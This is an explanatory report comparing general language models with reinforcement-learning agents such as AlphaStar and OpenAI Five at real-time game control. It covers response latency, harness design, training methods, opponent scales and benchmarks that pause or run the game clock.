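# Real-Time Control by General Language Models Compared with Purpose-Trained Reinforcement Learning Agents

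## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Real-time control is the task of choosing actions in a world that keeps changing while the agent decides. Two kinds of AI system can attempt it. A purpose-trained agent is a neural network that its developers trained for one game or task, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn reward. Well-known examples are AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2. A general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, learned from broad data, much of it text, and plays the game without any training on it. Most of the evidence on how the two compare comes from strategy games, where a player directs dozens of units at once and sees only part of the map.

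Whether a language model can control a task in real time depends on the timing, the interface, the opponent and how much of the work the model itself does.

Whether a game pauses while a model responds can by itself reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a much faster model that only picks from a list of options. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six game types. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point progress scale and Jev averaged 13.51. Notebookcheck's account of GPT-6 Astra playing through Valve's puzzle game Portal describes a setup that froze the game whenever the model needed to reason, so the playthrough is decent evidence about the model's puzzle solving but not about whether it can keep up with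 a running game.

The harness is the software that turns the state of the environment into model input and the model's output into actions. Harnesses differ enormously in how much they do. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a structured summary of a StarCraft II game and a menu of feasible commands, while ordinary game code decided where to place each building. An agent's success with a summary and a menu is weak evidence that it could succeed from screenshots.

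In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models played against one another in Brood War, the expansion to the first StarCraft. OpenAI's Astra, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games, but Swerdlow concluded that no model played beyond a beginner level.

The question of whose work a result reflects is harder, and it needs some notation.

### States, observations and policies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, treat the game as a partially observed decision problem, and the same description fits most other games. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything there is to know about it. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$. It chooses an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state by a transition rule $P$, and an observation rule $O$ determines what the agent sees next:

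$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim O(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

If there is an opponent, the next state also depends on the opponent's action, which the agent may never observe. A policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions up to time $t$. It uses the history because a single observation rarely determines the state.

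Each step also pays a reward $r_t$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the total reward the policy can expect over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

(Zhang and colleagues include a discount factor as well, which can make later rewards count for less.)

What the agent learns depends heavily on what earns reward. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the game company Electronic Arts, trained four small policies for the same two-against-two arena game, each for 10 million steps. The "Combat" policy earned reward for dealing damage and facing the enemy. The "Navigate" policy earned reward for getting closer to the goal and none for fighting. All four policies had the same inputs and controls, but each became a specialist in a different skill.

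In self-play, the agent trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and no stronger player is needed. A known weakness is that the copies can settle into habits that exploit each other but fail against other opponents. When Hösch and colleagues trained a single network to play the whole game, they guarded against this by following 15 million steps of self-play with 15 million more against a simple scripted team.

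For language models, *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of over 360 game tasks, uses the same objective but writes the policy as $\pi_{\theta,\eta}$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\eta$ is the harness, which builds the prompts, keeps the memory and interprets the replies. Under this definition, a score applies to the model and harness together, so changing only the harness creates a new policy that has to be measured again.

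### Why answering takes a language model so long

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It reads the input, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. No token can start before the previous one exists. *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction* (2025) accordingly splits a model's delay into two parts, encoding the input and generating the output. When the output is long the second part dominates, and Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, reduce the whole delay to a product:

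$$\text{decoding time} = \text{tokens generated} \times \text{time per token}$$

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token of it adds to the delay. At 50 tokens a second, a model would take a fifth of a second to generate a ten-token command, or just over 20 seconds if it first generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning. StarCraft II runs about 22.4 game loops (state updates) a second at its standard competitive speed, so the command alone would take four or five game loops and the command with reasoning more than 450. A purpose-trained network doesn't generate this reasoning text. The specialists that Hösch and colleagues trained each chose an action 12.5 times a second.

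Here, latency means the time from an observation to the execution of the action chosen from it. Pan and colleagues call this "action age" and use "latency" for the time until the reply arrives, which can be shorter because the reply may then have to wait for the next update. In one of their games of Snake, the model observed the board at update 201 and chose to turn left, which was safe at that point. Its reply took 824 milliseconds and the game updated every 667, so the snake moved one square down before turning and hit a fatal obstacle. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call acting on an outdated observation the stale state problem.

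Skipping the reasoning is an obvious remedy, but good decisions often depend on it, as GPT-6.1-sol's lead in the paused games suggests.

### One battle in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather minerals and gas, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. In one recorded game, which illustrates what a controller faces, Ma and colleagues' system played Protoss, one of the three races, against a Zerg opponent. At 7:24 on the game clock, the system ordered an upgrade for its front-line infantry, and at 7:33 it sent the army to attack. About 200 game loops passed between the two orders. The system won at 12:48.

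The state at 7:33 included every Zerg unit on the map, the minerals the Zerg player had banked and whatever its buildings were producing, but the observation included very little of this. *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) explains that fog of war hides enemy units unless they are within sight of a friendly one, so a player has to infer the opponent's strategy from what scouts happen to find.

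The effect of this hidden information can be measured. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to predict what a player would observe five seconds later. Its error for the player's own minerals and gas was less than half that of assuming nothing would change. For the position of enemy forces, its error was slightly higher than under that assumption (18.09 against 16.13). Giving the model earlier observations helped, but only a little with predictions about the enemy. The difficulty seems to come mostly from missing information, which a faster or cleverer reading of the same screen would not supply.

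The number of possible actions is a separate problem. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) roughly estimates that in the original StarCraft, 50 units with about 25 meaningfully different actions each give $25^{50}$, or nearly $10^{70}$, joint choices at each turn, and there are about 24 turns a second. No controller weighs these one by one, so designers choose an action abstraction, which is the level at which the model decides, from single unit orders up to strategic plans. At 7:33 the controller issued one "attack" command and game code passed it on to the army.

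Players divide the work into micro and macro. *DefogGAN* (2020) defines micro-management as controlling units individually and macro-management as producing units and expanding production into new regions. The two compete for attention. In the recorded game, after launching the attack, the controller ordered a new technology building at 9:51, its first High Templar (a spellcaster) at 10:34 and another building at 10:58. Micro and macro also run on different timescales, since a unit that retreats half a second late may die, whereas the effects of neglecting the economy may not show for minutes. Games tend to run past ten minutes and sometimes past an hour, according to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021).

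### Reading the scores

Actions per minute, or APM, is the number of commands a player issues each minute. Scientific American reports that professionals make more than 300. The ten leading model configurations in Swerdlow's table made between 8 and 26. A higher APM does not guarantee better play. Astra made 25.7 actions per minute at low reasoning effort and won 14 of 18 games, while at the "xhigh" setting it made 12.6 and won every game, though its opponents in these games were other slow models. A machine could also win by clicking speed alone, which is one reason AlphaStar's developers capped its APM, as they explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

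Most StarCraft II tests use the built-in AI, the scripted opponent that ships with the game. Researchers number its difficulty levels, with 5, 6 and 7 being Hard, Harder and VeryHard. Level 7 is the strongest that plays by the normal rules. Higher levels cheat, with advantages such as double income or sight through the fog of war.

The usual score is the win rate, the share of games won. It means little without the opponent, the clock and the number of games. Ma and colleagues' system won both of its games against level 7, but a controller with an even chance in each game would do that one time in four, and Ma and colleagues say the sample is too small for a reliable rate. The best system of Zhang and colleagues won 10 of 20 games at the same level, which is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The two results should not be compared directly in any case, because the maps and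 races differed, and Zhang and colleagues paused the engine at each decision, as they say most language-model StarCraft II studies do, whereas Ma and colleagues let the game run.

### Four ways to use a language model

Researchers have tried four arrangements, and they differ mainly in when the model does its reasoning.

In direct play, the simplest arrangement, the model chooses the actions while the game runs, as in Swerdlow's matches, so every decision incurs the model's full latency. In *OpenRA-RL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a platform for the strategy game Red Alert, the engine updates about 25 times a second and one model decision can take over two seconds, so about 50 updates can pass during a single decision. If no command has arrived when an update is due, the engine carries on without one.

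A planner with a fast controller is a system in which one component sets the plan and a faster one acts on it. In Ma and colleagues' system, GPT-6 Astra revises the strategy roughly once per minute of game time, and Jev picks a command up to once a second based on the current plan. Hösch and colleagues use a language model, Gemma 3 27B, to decide about twice a second which of their four trained specialists each of the two team members should follow. It is hard to tell how much of that system's performance to credit to the language model, because the part that aims and shoots is a set of purpose-trained agents.

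With a model-written controller, the model does its reasoning before play. It writes a program, and the program then plays without calling the model. Qiu and colleagues call this "code as policy", as opposed to "model as policy", and write it as

$$(a_t, m_{t+1}) = \pi_k(o_t, m_t)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th version of the program and $m_t$ is whatever it has stored from earlier frames. Between attempts the model can study the recording and write version $k+1$. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gives each model one hour to write a Brood War program in C++, then plays it against programs that people wrote. The delay during play shrinks to the program's own running time. The price is that nothing in the match can reason about a situation the program does not cover.

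The last arrangement is to train the model itself under time pressure. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that moved on after a fixed number of generated tokens, so that the model could learn when thinking longer was worth the lost time. Such a model no longer fits the definition of a general language model given above, at least for those games, and is closer to a purpose-trained agent that started from text. How close depends on what the developers held back for testing. Schneider and colleagues kept one task per game out of training, while Qiu and colleagues trained a controller on 395 browser games and tested it on entirely different ones, which is a stricter test of whether the skill is general.

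Some systems fall between these arrangements. In Pan and colleagues' system, GPT-6.1-sol analyzes Jev's failures between games and writes instructions that Jev follows in the next game, so the slow model provides neither a live plan nor a program. Jev still makes every decision during play, but some of the game knowledge it uses comes from GPT-6.1-sol.

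## What purpose-trained agents have achieved

Two systems set the standard for real-time control of a complicated game in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. Both learned a single game at great expense and played it under restrictions that matter for any comparison with a language model. Later agents have mostly made such results cheaper to obtain.

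### AlphaStar

According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ranking. For each of the three races, DeepMind trained a network to predict the human player's next action from the game so far, then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The extra training raised the network's win rate against the built-in Elite AI (level 7) from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss. The agents that had only imitated people placed above 84% of human players on Battle.net, the official online matchmaking system.

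The next stage of training used reinforcement learning. The main reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, which gives little guidance in a game with thousands of actions. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft clumsily when it first builds them and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units before it learns what aircraft are good for. To counter this, DeepMind continued to use the human games. It penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities strayed from those of the imitation network, and in some games it gave the agent extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

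These aids made the agent much stronger. In a cut-down experiment on one map, an agent with all of them reached an Elo rating of 1,540. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.) An agent without any human data reached 149, below the game's own "Very Easy" AI at 418.

Self-play has a further problem in StarCraft, because strategies can beat one another in a circle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that only ever meets its latest copy can go around the circle forever. DeepMind therefore built up a league, a growing population of frozen past versions, and had each main agent $A$ draw many of its opponents from it with a probability that depended on how hard the opponent $B$ was to beat:

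$$P(B) \propto \left(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p$$

The exponent $p$ sets how strongly the draw favors hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that $A$ beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25 and one it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so the harder opponent is drawn 25 times as often. An opponent that $A$ always beats gets a weight of 0 and is never drawn.

The league had three main agents, one per race, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could rely on a single trick, because a trick that worked was enough to make the main agents learn a counter. In the cut-down experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,824. In the full league, DeepMind found about 3 million circles that included at least one exploiter but only about 200 among the main agents alone, which suggests that the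 main agents were improving overall rather than just cycling through strategies that beat one another.

The network received data rather than a picture: a list of up to 512 units and buildings with their positions, health and other attributes, a map on a 128-by-128 grid, and the player's own resources. Fog of war applied as usual. The agent also had to move a camera, as a person does, and it received only the type, owner and position of enemy units outside the camera's view. Each action specified what to do, which units should do it, the target, whether to queue or repeat the order, and how long to wait before observing the game again. There were about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar could command any subset of its units, so its actions were much finer-grained than the single "attack" command in the Protoss game described earlier.

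DeepMind set the agent's speed limits in consultation with professional players. The agent could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. In its final games it averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players, and its peaks were well below theirs. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It then waited 370 milliseconds on average, and sometimes seconds, before observing the game again, so it could be late to detect unexpected events.

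Training took 44 days. Each of the 12 agents in the league used 32 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, for a total of 384 chips and nearly 17,000 chip-days. Each agent also played 16,000 matches at once on ordinary processors. The finished agent could run on one high-end consumer graphics card.

For the final test, AlphaStar played 30 games with each race on Battle.net under anonymous accounts. Its match-making ratings (MMR), which Battle.net uses to rank players, were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings put it in the Grandmaster league with every race and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), called the agent the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without game restrictions. The claim is fair as far as the game's rules are concerned, but AlphaStar played on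 only four of the seven maps then in use.

Whether AlphaStar was superhuman is less clear, though later accounts often say it was. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised the project, was rated 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best rating. In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, but it had no camera to manage and a looser limit on its actions. It played one race on one map, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. An early version that had to manage a camera then lost to Komincz.

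### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is played between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game typically lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that ran five copies of one network, one for each hero on a team. The copies had identical parameters and received nearly identical observations, because teammates in Dota 2 share whatever any of them can see. An additional input identified the hero that each copy controlled.

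Each observation contained about 16,000 values, taken from the game's software rather than the screen. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the network acted on every fourth frame, so it made 7.5 decisions a second and roughly 20,000 in a game. It chose each time from between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. The game ran for four more frames while the network computed its choice, so the agent could respond to an event in 217 milliseconds on average. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

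Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five started from random play and learned almost entirely from games against itself, 80% of them against its latest version and 20% against older ones. To make up for the lack of human examples, OpenAI gave it a detailed reward. Each hero received 5 points for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. The system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a team could not gain by an exchange that helped its opponents equally.

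A reward for individual deeds can make for selfish players. OpenAI dealt with this through a parameter it called team spirit, written $\tau$. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ by itself and the team's average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero's final reward is

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

If one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. Training started at $\tau = 0.3$, where the hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06, and ended at $\tau = 1$, where all five receive 0.2. Starting with a low $\tau$ helped because a hero can learn basic skills faster when its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

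The detailed reward helped but was not strictly necessary. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only winning or losing, the network learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written bot consistently.

The training run lasted ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, with 180 days of actual training. By the match against the champions, it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or around $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. This figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Most of the rest went on playing the games.

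In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. Berner and colleagues list 12 games against professional teams from that October onward, and it won all of them. The last two were on April 13, 2019, against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned.

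OpenAI Five played under heavier restrictions than AlphaStar. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed the items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra engineering, so each copy of the network directed only one hero. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and the courier, a unit that delivers items. OpenAI Five is therefore very good evidence that trained networks can coordinate a small team at speed, but weaker evidence about directing an army, for which AlphaStar is the better reference.

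### Agents since 2019

Several groups have built on AlphaStar. The examples in *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) include DI-star, which can run on a home computer, and ROA-Star, which gave the league's exploiters explicit goals and improved the agent's model of its opponent. The paper describes ROA-Star's results against professional players as impressive but gives no scores, so it is hard to say whether ROA-Star outperformed AlphaStar.

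Work on a simpler game, Generals.io, is better documented. Two players spread armies over a grid under fog of war, and each tries to capture the other's general. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, describes two attempts. The first resembled AlphaStar's training on a smaller scale, with imitation of human games, extra rewards and a small pool of past opponents, and it reached roughly the top 25 players. For the second, Straka rewrote the game simulator to run on graphics processors. This increased the simulator's speed from about 3,500 steps a second to about 50 million, so the second agent could train on 260 billion steps, compared with 143 million for the first.

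With that much experience, Straka could drop the human games, the extra rewards and the pool of opponents. The new agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It won 199 of 269 games against the two highest-ranked human players and took first place on the leaderboard, which had over 5,000 players according to Straka and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. (Other people have since built on the published code, and Straka now ranks the agent second.) AlphaStar may therefore have depended on human games partly because it had too little experience to learn without them. But a Generals.io player chooses one move per turn from a few hundred options, so there is far less to search than in StarCraft.

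The agent also handles hidden information very well. Straka found that activity in one part of the network tracks the enemy general's probable location, often correctly within a few moves, although nobody programmed it to do this.

In October 2026 a hobbyist posting as ToraxXx presented an agent for Warcraft III, a strategy game from the makers of StarCraft. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent wins 90% of its games against the "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects double income. The agent reads numerical game data and trained entirely on one desktop computer. During training, the system kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half the time, which gave it plenty of both wins and losses to learn from.

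That is an impressive result for one person's hardware, but the 90% figure is weaker evidence of skill than it might seem. The adjustable income implies that the agent practised against the same built-in AI that it later beat, and that AI follows a script even when it has extra money. Voss does not report the number of games or any results against people.

Reinforcement learning has also produced fast control in the physical world. University of Zurich researchers reported in 2023 that Swift, a racing drone trained in simulation, had won races against champion human pilots. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, reports Skild's account of how its robot learned to dribble, shield the ball, tackle and get back up by playing against earlier versions of itself in simulation. Early games with four robots show some passing. Skild first trained S1 as a general robotics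 model on human data, so the soccer player is a general model that became a specialist through self-play. The company expects this method to take robots far beyond human ability, but these soccer skills don't yet show that.

### Why these agents are fast

A trained agent does very little computation per decision. AlphaStar used 55 million parameters during play, OpenAI Five used 159 million and Straka's agent used 15.4 million, while large language models have billions. More importantly, a trained agent runs its network about once per action. Each run, called a forward pass, turns the agent's observation into a probability for each possible action. A language model needs a forward pass for every token it writes, one after another.

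AlphaStar also has some of this sequential delay, because it chooses the parts of an action one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. But an action has only about six parts, while a chain of written reasoning can have thousands of tokens. In the 19 seconds that GPT-6.1-sol took per response in Pan and colleagues' games, OpenAI Five would have made more than 140 decisions.

The agents can do without written reasoning because training has already done most of the work. Over millions of games, the network's parameters come to encode which actions tend to lead to a win from which situations, and during play the agent only has to apply them. A memory inside the network carries information from one step to the next. (Straka's agent instead receives a hand-designed summary of the game so far.)

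Besides fast reactions, purpose-trained agents can learn to pursue rewards many minutes away without writing down a plan. Berner and colleagues varied how far into the future rewards counted during training, and their agent kept improving as they extended this horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes.

Training can also prepare an agent for its own latency. OpenAI Five always acted on observations four frames old, in both training and matches, so it learned a policy that works with slightly outdated information. A general language model has not been trained for its delay, which is also much longer and varies from one reply to the next.

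### Is the standard a fair one?

Both 2019 agents got their information from the game's software, so they didn't have to read a screen. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI Five received everything visible at once, whereas a person has to click through the map and menus, but they doubt that this biased the results much. The advantage is probably real, since AlphaStar did worse with a camera than without one. However, it makes a comparison with language models unfair only when the language model has to play from screenshots. Many harnesses for language models, such as the one in *JEV-Star*, also supply a structured summary of the game.

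It is harder to tell whether the agents won through better decisions or only through better mechanical control. AlphaStar acted less often than people did, and in the scaled-down experiment it got worse when DeepMind raised the limit on its actions. But action counts can understate a machine's advantage, because AlphaStar could carry out precise and unrelated orders one after another. Its developers admit that its actions are hard to compare with human ones. Wünsch, who co-wrote the AlphaStar paper, described its control as "excellent and precise" but not beyond what a person could theoretically manage.

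The agent trained only to imitate people had an average rating of 3,699. After reinforcement learning, the average across the three races was about 6,050. Precise clicking alone can't explain the gap, because both agents had it and used the same interface under the same limits. Some of the improvement may still come from better control of individual units ("micro"), which is a skill, but one that comes more easily to a machine.

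People might also beat a trained agent by finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. AlphaStar's games are weak evidence of this, because its opponents didn't know they were playing it and rarely had a chance to study it. OpenAI Five's public games were a better test. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once.

More recent evidence from long series of games supports the same conclusion. One of the two top Generals.io players played Straka's agent 230 times, knowing that it was a bot, and won 58 games. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records 20 games of Stratego, a turn-based board game with hidden pieces, between the agent Ataraxos and a four-time world champion. The champion knew that the agent's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses in it. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It searches ahead during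 play, so its results are not evidence about speed.

Weaker agents have exploitable habits. Straka's first agent went through a stage of attacking constantly, which got it into the top 100, but players who knew how to defend and build up an advantage could beat it. Enough training seems to remove most exploitable habits, although nobody can show that it removes them all.

Training cost was once the most obvious complaint about purpose-trained agents. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post written after the 2019 results, attributed the scarcity of similar work to the engineering and computing resources those results required, and showed that an agent could learn a smaller strategy game within hours on one graphics processor. Costs have since fallen for much harder games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using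 Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that training their agent, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars. Earlier efforts costing millions had failed to reach the level of top Stratego players. Straka's agent took 28 processor-days to train. However, nobody in these sources has repeated AlphaStar's result in StarCraft II at such a low cost, and the savings depend on a simulator that can play an enormous number of games quickly, which many tasks outside games lack.

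Trained agents are weakest when the task changes. A few weeks before AlphaStar's test, Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, replaced some of the game's maps. DeepMind limited the test to the four maps the agent had already trained on instead of retraining it.

OpenAI had to adapt to changes about every two weeks because Dota 2's developer released new versions and the team expanded what the agent could observe and do. It developed methods called surgery to fit the existing network to the changed game while keeping its skill. When the team added an input, for example, it set the new connections to zero, so the network at first behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the input. OpenAI switched to the final version of the game only eight days before the match against OG, and the agent was ready in time.

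So trained agents can adapt to modest changes, but only with more training and a team of engineers to manage it. Training a new agent from scratch on the final version took OpenAI two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, though the new agent then beat the old one in over 98% of games. Nothing that AlphaStar learned would let it play Dota 2. A general language model can at least attempt a new game from a description of the rules, which is the main reason to compare the two.

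### A scale of opponents

Later results for language models come from many different opponents, and a rough scale helps to place them. StarCraft II is the best game for this because AlphaStar's tests connect the built-in AI with human ratings. Blizzard's model for predicting results, which AlphaStar's developers used to compute its final rating, gives a player rated $r_1$ the following chance against one rated $r_2$:

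$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 100 points means winning about 57% of games, 568 points about 84%, and 1,000 points about 96%.

The Protoss agent that had only imitated people had a rating of 3,607 and beat Elite 96% of the time. If the formula holds for scripted opponents, Elite's rating would be around 2,600. It may not hold very well, since a script makes the same mistakes in every game and some opponents will exploit them more than others. Still, 2,600 is within the range of ordinary players. *Adaptive Command* tested its system with four "intermediate" players rated from 1,923 to 3,496 and four experts rated between 5,005 and 5,600.

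| Opponent | Approximate strength | Results of trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II built-in AI, level 7 (Elite) | About 2,600 MMR, by the estimate above | AlphaStar after imitation alone won 96% |
| Built-in AI that cheats | Stronger economy or vision, but still a script | The Warcraft III agent won 90% against "insane" |
| Hand-written bots | From beginner level to strong ladder player, depending on the game | Straka's agent won 20–0 against the best one for Generals.io |
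| Good human player | 3,500 MMR marks the top 22% | AlphaStar after imitation alone averaged 3,699 |
| Grandmaster | 5,005 to 5,600 MMR among the four experts in *Adaptive Command* | AlphaStar's final ratings were 5,835 to 6,275 |
| Professional | Wünsch had 6,336 MMR | Early AlphaStar won 10–0 under looser limits; OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 |

Hand-written bots are the hardest to rank. In Generals.io, the bot Human.exe beat many experienced players. Straka's first agent, which ranked around the top 25, won only 55% of its games against Human.exe. OpenAI's scripted Dota 2 bot could defeat beginners but not amateurs. In StarCraft as of 2019, no bot had beaten even a high-level casual player, according to AlphaStar's developers, and the most successful bots relied on tens of thousands of actions per minute or a view of the whole map.

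Zhang and colleagues' language model system won half its games against level 7, which would put it somewhere near 2,600 on this scale. The small sample alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 300 points either way, and the game paused while the system chose its actions. AlphaStar played in real time, and its rating with its weakest race was more than 3,000 points higher.

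## Measuring whether a language model answers in time

A test that pauses the game for each reply runs a different loop from a test that lets the game continue. In the synchronous loop, the program sends the model an observation, waits for the reply, applies the action and only then updates the game. The model can take a second or an hour, and its action always meets the state it observed. In the real-time loop, the program waits only for a fixed interval, which Schneider and colleagues write as $\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$, and then updates the game with whatever it has:

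$$a_t = \begin{cases} \hat{a}_t & \text{if the model's action is ready when the interval ends} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{a}_t$ is the model's action and $\varnothing$ is a null action, meaning that the environment advances without a new command. If the interval is long enough for every reply, the real-time loop behaves exactly like the synchronous one. The difficulty of a real-time test therefore depends on the interval, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing its length.

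How much harm a missing answer does depends on what the game does by default. In the Snake game that Wen and colleagues built, a snake without a new order keeps going in the same direction, which is harmless on an open board but fatal when a wall is directly ahead. In their cooking game, the character stands still and only loses time. In Pan and colleagues' version of Mario, the last command stays active, so Mario can run into an enemy that he should have jumped over while the model is still generating its answer. A missing answer usually does less harm in StarCraft II, because workers keep mining and idle soldiers shoot at enemies in range without an order. This probably helps slow models a good deal.

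### From tokens to seconds

Whether a reply fits into the interval depends mostly on its decoding time, which is the number of tokens times the time per token. A reply of 500 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 5 seconds, during which StarCraft II runs 112 game loops. Wen and colleagues tested this relation on DeepSeek's public service by plotting the total running time of their games against the number of tokens generated. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.047 seconds per token, or about 21 tokens a second. At that rate, 500 tokens take 24 seconds, or about 530 game loops.

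The formula leaves out network delay, any queue at the provider, and the time the model needs to read its input, which Epoch AI, a research group, has measured separately for prompts of different lengths. These delays can make up most of the wait for a ten-token command.

Leading models in late 2026 write at roughly 45 to 70 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed and price of AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second at its highest reasoning effort ("max") and 47 at "xhigh", or about two tokens per StarCraft II game loop. Speeds vary with server load and other factors, and another Artificial Analysis snapshot lists the "max" setting at 71. The company lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode about 2.5 times as quick.

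Some models are much faster. AI := Driven (2026), a news site, reported in March that Mercury 2 ran at about 655 tokens a second in independent tests. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens together instead of one by one. The site describes it as less capable than the leading models.

The number of tokens a model generates affects its response time far more than its output speed does. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model at "max" takes 214 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, because it reasons first. At low effort the wait is 2.5 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis. The wait at "max" is almost 90 times as long, whereas output speed at that setting varies by a factor of less than two between snapshots. Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with its highest effort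 setting using 11 times as many tokens as its lowest (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

These waits come from general test prompts, and choosing a move in a game may take less reasoning, but even a 2.5-second wait lasts 55 game loops.

### What a paused game hides

A benchmark that pauses the game while the model responds can't measure the effects of delay. Two models that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a thousand times as long. Combining the score with the model's speed afterward doesn't fix this, because the score doesn't include the collisions and missed opportunities that the delay would have caused. Measuring those requires running the same tasks in real time.

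In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used 100 small visual games, whose clocks they could slow down or stop, to measure whether language models answer in time. In one game, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a keyboard that keeps rotating. The models saw screenshots and acted through a mouse and keyboard.

| Speed of the game | GPT-6 Astra's pass rate at "xhigh" effort |
|---|---|
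| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused for each reply | 75% |

The tasks, the model and its reasoning effort were the same throughout, so lack of time accounts for most of Astra's failures at normal speed. A paused test can also mislead someone choosing a reasoning setting. In the same experiment, raising the effort from low to "xhigh" lifted the pass rate from 58% to 75% with the games paused, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed, a difference of one game.

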